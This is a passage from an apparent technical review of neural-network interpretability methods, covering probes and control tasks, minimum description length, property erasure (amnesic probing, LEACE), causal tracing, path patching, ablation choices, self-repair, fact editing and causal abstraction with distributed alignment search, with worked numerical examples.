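The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and over 21 points on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

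Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for the control task is a lookup table, and that knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising, so a probe should not be penalised for memorising. Random tags can also be in the representation, because each tag depends only on the word and the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that uses prompts to get the tags out of a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although the other tests suggested the opposite.

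Control tasks remain useful when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes score higher than these controls by about 0.28 on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

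### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much work a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With the online code, she sends them in blocks that end at examples t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The first block goes without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. The total length is

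L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where the sum runs over i = 1, …, S−1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels, in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits. If the pattern is obvious and the probe needs only 0.1 bits per label after that, the other three blocks take 10 + 20 + 40 bits, and the total is 170. If the pattern is obscure and the probe needs 0.9, then 0.6, then 0.1 bits per label, they take 90 + 120 + 40 bits, and the total is 350. Both probes end up equally good, so a test of final accuracy would not show the difference.

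Voita and Titov applied this to the same ELMo representations and random tags, with a larger probe. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before ELMo uses any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. A second method, which explicitly counts the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar results.

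Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment on parts of speech, probes on the first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but the codes were 192 kilobits long for the trained network and 294 for the random one. The online code was shorter for the trained network on all seven linguistic tasks tested.

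The code length still depends on the type of probe and the training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on. It also depends on the size of the dataset, because a larger one spreads the extra bits needed for learning over more labels. Code lengths are therefore best compared within the same setup.

### Weak and powerful probes

Many researchers prefer weak probes because a weak probe can learn little of the task on its own. Pimentel and colleagues instead argue for the strongest probe available. Any probe's loss is an upper bound on H(T|R), the uncertainty about the label T that remains once the representation R is known, so a better probe gives a better estimate of the mutual information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

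The argument is correct for mutual information, but their theorem already gives the answer for a perfect probe. Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect. They trained 50 networks for each estimate, kept the best, and compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors identify the word, so in theory they hold at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages. Even with these powerful probes, the estimates depended on what a particular kind of decoder could learn from a particular amount of data.

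The two sides are therefore answering different questions, and researchers should justify their choice of decoder. Linear probes are a reasonable choice for transformers because attention and the MLP both start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next component can use linearly decodable information immediately. But adding one ReLU unit was enough to make the exclusive-or linearly decodable, so a failed linear probe does not show that the rest of the network cannot use a property.

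### How much of its input a layer preserves

Decoders can also measure usable information without labels, as in the reconstruction study by Spiridonov and colleagues. They studied nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every small patch of its input, so they sampled one patch from each of 40,000 images, passed it through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to recover the patch from the output. They scored the decoder by its R² on patches from 8,000 other images.

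For layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end in seven of the nine classifiers. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose to 0.79 in the last layer. Effective compression predicted R² better than depth did. It is the number of directions needed to capture 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Its rank correlation with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 in the eight networks with enough layers to test. Four layers of ResNet50 have the same shape but differ in effective compression (6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6), and R² is lower where compression is higher (0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, in the same order).

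To measure what training contributed, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced one layer's weights with random ones, kept the same input patches, and fitted a new decoder. Including four networks trained on smaller image collections, they made 13 comparisons, and the trained weights preserved less of the input in 10 of them. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in one version of ResNet18, which is small compared with the fall over depth. They also copied single properties of the trained weights into the random layer and found opposing effects that partly cancel. Copying the directions of the trained filters (their singular vectors) raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks, while matching how often the trained units are active lowered it in all 13.

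The small differences between trained and random layers are the least secure part of the study. Wider decoders recovered more wherever the layer was a bottleneck, so the scores there are lower bounds. However, widening the decoder changed the sign of the difference in only 2 of 20 cases. R² also gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. On tiny binary images, where the exact Shannon information can be computed, a linear decoder ranked task-trained and random layers in the same order as the Shannon information in only 67.8% of comparisons. A drop in R² is therefore weak evidence that training discarded Shannon information.

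### Removing a property

None of these measures shows whether the network uses what the decoder finds. In Huang and Chang's counting network, probes could read the count from activations that had no effect on the answer. A natural next step is to delete the property and see whether the network gets worse at its task.

Deleting the direction that a probe uses often doesn't remove the information it reads. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a layer stores the same yes-or-no value twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a newly fitted one works perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because y is still in the layer. In small networks trained on formal tasks, newly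 fitted probes recovered their original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had used a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes the directions the classifier uses, trains another on what is left, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Linear probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information only changed word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six linguistic properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the phrase-start information did lower accuracy, from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random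 directions did.

Repeated deletion can destroy much else. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, from the average of that label's activations to the average of the rest. LEACE makes the smallest change that removes all linear information about the property. For labels that describe a word's grammatical role in the sentence, the results were as follows, from an original accuracy of 94.1%:

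| Method | Projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Iterative projection did less damage than the same number of random deletions, so the huge drop it caused is not evidence about grammar. The gentler methods show an effect specific to grammar, but one estimate is twice the other. Removing a property can therefore provide evidence that it matters, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

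LEACE makes the covariance between the activations and the property zero (*LEACE*, 2023). For a yes-or-no property, this requires removing at most one direction, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). In Jiang's example, that direction is the diagonal, and removing it removes both copies of y. Zero covariance guarantees that no linear decoder can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But the exclusive-or of a and b already has zero covariance with both bits, so LEACE would leave the layer unchanged, and the next layer could still compute it. The guarantee can also fail within a subset of the data. Among inputs with a = 0, for example, the exclusive-or equals b, which a linear decoder can read.

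In Jiang's experiments on two tasks that require a network to track a changing state, deleting one probe direction reduced performance by less than 5%. Iterative projection removed 78% to 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions of the same size removed less than 4%. Those networks therefore depended on the deleted directions, though this does not show where the computation takes place. In one training run of the tenth combination, deleting 23 directions left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task. The property may have survived in a nonlinear form. Jiang cites a 2022 attempt by Ravfogel and others to remove nonlinear information as well, which blocked one type of nonlinear decoder but not another.

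## Measuring causal effects inside a network

Deleting a property from a layer is one kind of intervention. Researchers can say exactly what such an experiment measures by using causal inference, which is also used to analyse drug trials.

### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. A neural network has this form. Its variables are the input, the activations and the output, and its equations are the layers' formulas with their trained weights. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change these variables exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

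Experimenting on a network avoids two difficulties of field data. First, if people who take a drug recover more often, a hidden factor may explain both why they took it and why they recovered, but an experimenter who sets an activation directly knows what caused the change. Second, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a network can process the same sentence with and without the intervention while everything else stays the same.

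The experimenter still has to choose the variables, which may be single units, whole layers or attention heads. (Each attention layer contains several heads, which weight the other positions independently and add their results to the residual stream.) The experimenter also has to choose a comparison input, because an activation has an effect only relative to another value it could have had, and an output measure. This measure may be the probability of a word or the difference between two words' logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

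### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose X affects Y both directly and through a mediator M, with M = 3X and Y = 2M + X. The experiment raises X from 0 to 1.

| Run | X | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect: change X and let M follow | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Direct effect: change X but hold M at its old value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect effect: keep X but give M its new value | 0 | 3 | 6 |

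The total effect is 7, of which 6 passes through M and 1 is direct. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the equations are linear. If Y = 2M + X + MX, the total effect is 10, but the direct and indirect effects are still 1 and 6. The remaining 3 arises only when X and M change together, so it can't be assigned to either path alone.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used these definitions to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The paper defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a unit's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the unit the activation it had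 for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the unit at the activation it had for "nurse".

Over 2,873 sentences, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights. When the replacement word was "person" and the measure used "they" instead of a gendered pronoun, the effect fell to 7.5. A figure for "the gender effect" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which words were compared and how the output was measured.

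In a separate test on ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The other 134 heads may still matter, because many heads reduced the effect and the search picked those that increased it most. The bias also appeared in different places depending on whether heads or single units were changed. The most influential heads were in the middle layers, while the most influential units were in the initial token vectors and the first layer, though Vig and colleagues used different sentences for the two analyses.

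### Patching and causal tracing

Giving a mediator the value it had on another input is the same operation as patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find out where a language model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the network three times:

1. In the clean run, the network completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter records every activation.
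2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of "Space Needle", so the network usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but resets one activation vector to its clean value. The rest of the network computes as usual.

The total effect is the drop in the probability of "Seattle" from the first run to the second. The indirect effect of the restored vector is the rise in that probability from the second run to the third.

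The total effect in GPT-2 XL, averaged across 1,000 facts, was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues then fixed the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values and repeated the restorations. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while the effect of restoring higher layers changed little. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

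Causal tracing restores part of a damaged run, but an experimenter can also damage part of a clean one. The two experiments can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both carry the answer:

| How the output uses them | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Answer returns | No change |
| Both are needed | No change | Answer is lost |

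Restoration tests whether A is sufficient, and corruption tests whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse an earlier recommendation to do both.

### From paths to a circuit

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result does not show which later components pass the effect on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these routes. They studied how GPT-2 small finds the missing name in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The procedure has three steps:

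1. Run the network on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record the activations.
2. Choose a sending head and a receiver. Run the original sentence again, but let the receiver get the sender's output from the other version. This change can travel through the residual stream and MLPs, but not through other heads.
3. Compute everything after the receiver as usual, and record how far the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John".

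Wang and colleagues first used the output as the receiver, which identified the heads that affect the answer directly. They then used those heads as the receivers in the next search, and repeated this process back towards the input. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Their output leads later heads to reduce the attention paid to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

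The full circuit has 26 heads. To score it, Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with averages and left the MLPs intact. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the whole network's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the network's performance.

A high score does not guarantee that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the heads that can take over when others fail came within 0.1 of the network's score, closer than the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and compared the results. When they chose heads at random, the full circuit and the network stayed close. But the circuit had missed something that could affect the task, because a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly the whole original logit difference.

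It did lead to a correct prediction, however. If the network finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary raised the rate at which the network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

Researchers have automated much of this search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACDC, which repeatedly removes the connections whose patching has the smallest effect on the output. Testing k components on n examples takes about n × k runs, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates every effect from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradient:

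effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient of the output measure

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes. The estimate can be wrong when this rate isn't constant. Suppose the output is ReLU(a) and a changes from −1 to 3. The gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but the true effect is 3. A more accurate variant averages the gradient over points between the two inputs. If a changes at a steady rate between them, the average gradient is ¾, and the estimate is 4 × ¾ = 3.

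### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Circuit scores also depend on how the experimenter removes the rest of the network. Zero ablation tests what happens if a component contributes nothing. Mean ablation keeps its typical contribution but removes whatever varies with the input. Resampled ablation uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Three made-up components show how far the results can differ:

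| Component's activation | Output | Average change: zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is always 5 | A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B is −1 or 1, equally often | The absolute value of B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C is 4 or 6, equally often | C | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The output depends on A, but A carries no information about the input, so only zero ablation has an effect. Mean ablation sets B to its mean of 0, a value B never takes on a real input, so the output changes even though it does not depend on B's sign.

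Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a real case that resembles A. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong options by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. Replacing the selected units' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. These activations had a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical variation between questions of only 0.12. The answer depended on the selected units, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

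The same issue affects entire circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports 12 automatically discovered circuits, for two tasks in each of six model families. All scored at least 0.91 under patching, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

Zero ablation is a poor test of whether a component carries information about the input, because it also removes any constant contribution the component makes. Mean and resampled ablation require a choice of reference inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name was repeated.

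Patching in an activation that occurs on real inputs can still produce a combination of activations that no real input produces. Suppose Y = 2M + X + ReLU(M − 3X). On every real input M = 3X, so the last term is 0 and the total effect of raising X from 0 to 1 is still 7. Patching M to 3 while X stays at 0 gives 6 + 3 = 9, which exceeds the total effect because the patch activates a unit that is inactive on all real inputs.

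*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often produce activations outside the network's natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways and seem to confirm a false explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites Makelov and others, who showed that a patch can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and others, who replied by questioning how common such cases are.

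### Self-repair

Using path patching, Wang and colleagues found that the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output had the strongest positive direct effects on the answer. When they ablated all of these heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. An experimenter who saw only the ablation result might conclude that the original heads hardly mattered.

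Self-repair is the part of an ablated component's contribution that the rest of the network compensates for. If a head directly adds 2 to the correct word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have compensated for the other 1.5.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for the attention heads of Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of text, using resampled ablation. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the compensation was incomplete, so ablation still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits.

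Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so trains the network to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate even in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Ablating groups of components can reveal the backups, but even 12 components have 4,096 subsets.

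### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer, for example to make the model associate the Space Needle with Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to support the claim that the layer stored the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

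ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing was most strongly related to editing success when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, as in causal tracing.

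Causal tracing identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token, so Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is useless. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact, which fits the success of edits at several layers. The results undermine using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit, and treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored at that layer.

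### From tested inputs to new ones

A patching experiment measures an average effect over a particular set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues argue that extending the result to other prompts requires assuming that the relevant causal relationships stay the same. They cite cases in which this assumption failed, including edited facts that reverted when the question was rephrased. In their review, 41% of interpretability claims went one step beyond their evidence, typically by describing an intervention result with terms like "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. Language models made these judgements and agreed with one another only moderately, so the figure is approximate.

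They also warn that counterfactual claims about individual prompts are hard to verify. Anyone can rerun a network on the same prompt with a changed activation, but this shows only what that numerical change does. Verifying a claim about what would have happened if the model had recognised a request as harmful also requires knowing which activations correspond to recognising harm and what should stay fixed.

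Yavuz tested transfer directly with two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a question asking only for the country. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (France) to the final one (Paris). Patching random units never had this effect. The patches also worked on rephrasings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions. Patching in activations from unrelated two-step questions also greatly reduced the preference for the correct answer, so part of the original effect was general disruption.

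A circuit found on one example of a task can also fail on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two circuits in GPT-2, each found on a single example. They had 712 and 754 connections and shared only about 13% of their combined connections. On the second example, the whole network gave the correct answer 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and the circuit found on that example gave it 0.07 more. The circuit from the first example instead gave the wrong answer 0.22 more probability. This is only one pair, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

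Using more examples does not remove the problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a common discovery method returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. But in *CircuitKIT*, circuits found with different random seeds shared 80% to 92% of their combined components. Repeating a search on the same kind of prompt can therefore make a circuit look more general than it is. Researchers need to test claims about the wider task on prompts with different wording and structure.

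## Matching a network to an algorithm

Finding a circuit identifies the components that produce a behaviour, but not what they compute. Wang and colleagues went further by proposing an algorithm, in which GPT-2 small detects the repeated name and then copies the other one. Causal abstraction is a way to test such proposals. Researchers intervene on the network and on the proposed algorithm in parallel and check whether the two respond in the same way.

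### When an algorithm describes a network

Researchers write the algorithm as a causal graph, in which each node is a variable and arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. For the sum (a + b) + c, the graph has three input nodes, an intermediate node s = a + b, and an output node y = s + c. An alignment map translates the network's activations into values of these variables.

Beckers and Halpern gave an influential definition of abstraction in 2019, which Geiger and colleagues later generalised. In its constructive form, each variable of the algorithm gets its own set of units. The sets do not overlap, every value of a variable must correspond to some setting of its units, and the map can ignore any units left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place:

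translate(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

On the left, the experimenter changes some activations, runs the network and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the change first and applies it to the algorithm.

An abstraction can leave out a lot of detail and still satisfy this equation. Geiger and colleagues break this simplification down into three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. For example, a model of a bird that pecks at anything red can merge crimson and scarlet into one value, but it can't merge red and green, because the pecking depends on that difference.

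### Swapping an intermediate value

An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input but gives one variable the value it has on a source input. It is a form of patching in which the same swap in the algorithm predicts the network's output. The predicted output may not be the right answer for either input.

Take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), which sum to 6 and 15. If we replace the base input's a + b with the source's, the algorithm computes 9 + 3 = 12. An experimenter patches the units thought to hold a + b with their values from the source run and checks whether the network outputs 12.

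One swap is weak evidence, however. The same network might add b and c first, or a and c, and this pair of inputs can't tell these algorithms apart:

| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Result with source (4, 5, 6) | Result with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c | a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a + (b + c) | b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| (a + c) + b | a + c | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

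Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of test swaps after which the network's top answer matches the algorithm's answer. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

### Learning where a variable is

These tests require knowing which activations hold the variable, and it may not have any units to itself. Suppose a layer of the adding network has two units, u₁ = 0.6s − 0.8c and u₂ = 0.8s + 0.6c, where s is a + b. The output is −0.2u₁ + 1.4u₂, which works out to s + c. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping either unit gives the wrong result:

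| What the experimenter swaps | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Unit 1 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.76 |
| Unit 2 | −0.6 | 10.8 | 15.24 |
| The combination 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The layer stores s and c along tilted axes. If we rotate the axes, the first coordinate becomes 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂, which equals s, and the second becomes c. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives 12.

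Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base vector with those from the source, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
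4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network gives a higher probability to the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Unlike a probe, distributed alignment search learns to control the output, so it already includes an intervention.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated a standard test of the method, the hierarchical equality task. The input is four vectors, x₁ to x₄, of four numbers each. The answer is yes if the statements "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. A network with three layers of 16 units learned the task with over 99% accuracy.

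The network was compared with three algorithms. One computes both equalities and then compares them, one computes only the left equality as a separate step, and one copies x₁ and does everything else at the end. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so the answer is yes, and the first pair differs in the source input. Swapping in the source's value for the left equality should change the answer to no.

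With learned rotations, the results followed the pattern of the original experiment. IIA dropped substantially in the third layer for the two equality algorithms and stayed near 50% throughout for the algorithm that copies x₁. A natural conclusion is that the network computes the equalities, holds them in an accessible form in its early layers, and does not work by copying x₁.

### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

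Nothing in the definition of abstraction says that the map has to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer.
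- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption. A network that adds whole numbers might have a layer that gives every input different activations. (The two-unit layer above does not, since it gives (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) the same activations.) The activation vector would then identify the input, and the input determines every variable in any algorithm we might propose.

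There are also far more real numbers than inputs, so a map can re-encode the layer to make each new coordinate identify the input by itself. We can then declare that coordinate 1 stands for a + b, and look up the value of a + b from the input that coordinate 1 identifies.

Swapping coordinate 1 from the source (4, 5, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives a mixed code that belongs to no real input, so the map's designer can choose which activation vector it turns back into. The designer picks a vector from which the later layers output 12 to match (a + b) + c, or one from which they output 15 to match a + (b + c). The third assumption guarantees that such vectors exist. Because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many of them, enough to give every mixed code its own vector and keep the map invertible.

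The map therefore contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce them. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

The assumptions are fairly mild. They proved that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding, and they found that no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs gave identical activation vectors in the equality network. The third can fail in a language model whose last layer has too few dimensions for its vocabulary, but earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

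### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from examples. To test whether such a map can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding or widening layers.

On the equality task, a ten-layer map brought IIA close to 100% for both algorithms in every layer of the trained network. The drop in the third layer disappeared, so it had reflected how the network stored the equalities, not their absence. With the most powerful maps, IIA exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random.

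The algorithm that copies x₁ still scored about 50%. With 1.28 million training examples, the map did not get above 55% even on the examples it was trained on. With only 1,000, it got over 99% of them right, so it had enough capacity to memorise only a small set. In the trained network's third layer, the closest inputs with the same values for both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one. The layer still distinguished different values of x₁, but by margins so small that they would be hard for a map of limited power to use.

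The language-model experiment used the Pythia models and the missing-name task that Wang and colleagues had studied. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Replacing its value with the value from a sentence with the opposite order should make the model name the wrong person.

Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but models of all four sizes reached 100% IIA with random weights. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their random versions, perhaps because very small models end training with activations concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

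The random models violate the theorem's fifth assumption because they can't solve the task. They can still get a perfect score because IIA here measures what happens after a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. A perfect IIA therefore needs a separate check of the network's ordinary accuracy, though this check would not have exposed the random equality of scores in a network that does solve its task.

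Training did make the variable reachable with simpler maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start, but maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. Scores for rotations followed the model's own performance more closely and came near 100% only at the end.

### Three ways to restrict the map

The easiest restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, and the scores in the Pythia experiment look sensible. But this assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, a hypothesis that may be false for some features. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read their Pythia results as support for it, but say they can't justify the inference formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation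 may learn part of the task. Their paper cites earlier studies in which related methods scored above chance on random networks, so linear maps need a random baseline too.

Testing on held-out cases is a more direct check for overfitting, but those cases have to differ in content from the training cases. The maps that matched an algorithm to random language models had already passed a test on new examples. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed to generalise and IIA was low. This is a single experiment, and a genuine alignment might also fail on new names if the map had seen too few in training. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any alignment not tested on new content.

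The last option is to penalize the map's complexity, as description length does for probes. This allows nonlinear encodings without giving the map unlimited freedom. However, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and the debate about probes never resolved this problem either. Comparing trained and random networks at the same map complexity avoids some of the problem. In the Pythia experiment, such a comparison would show no benefit of training with an eight-layer map and a clear benefit with a one-layer map. That benefit would be evidence that training made the variable easier to manipulate, but not that the network runs the algorithm.

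### A patch that takes an unused path

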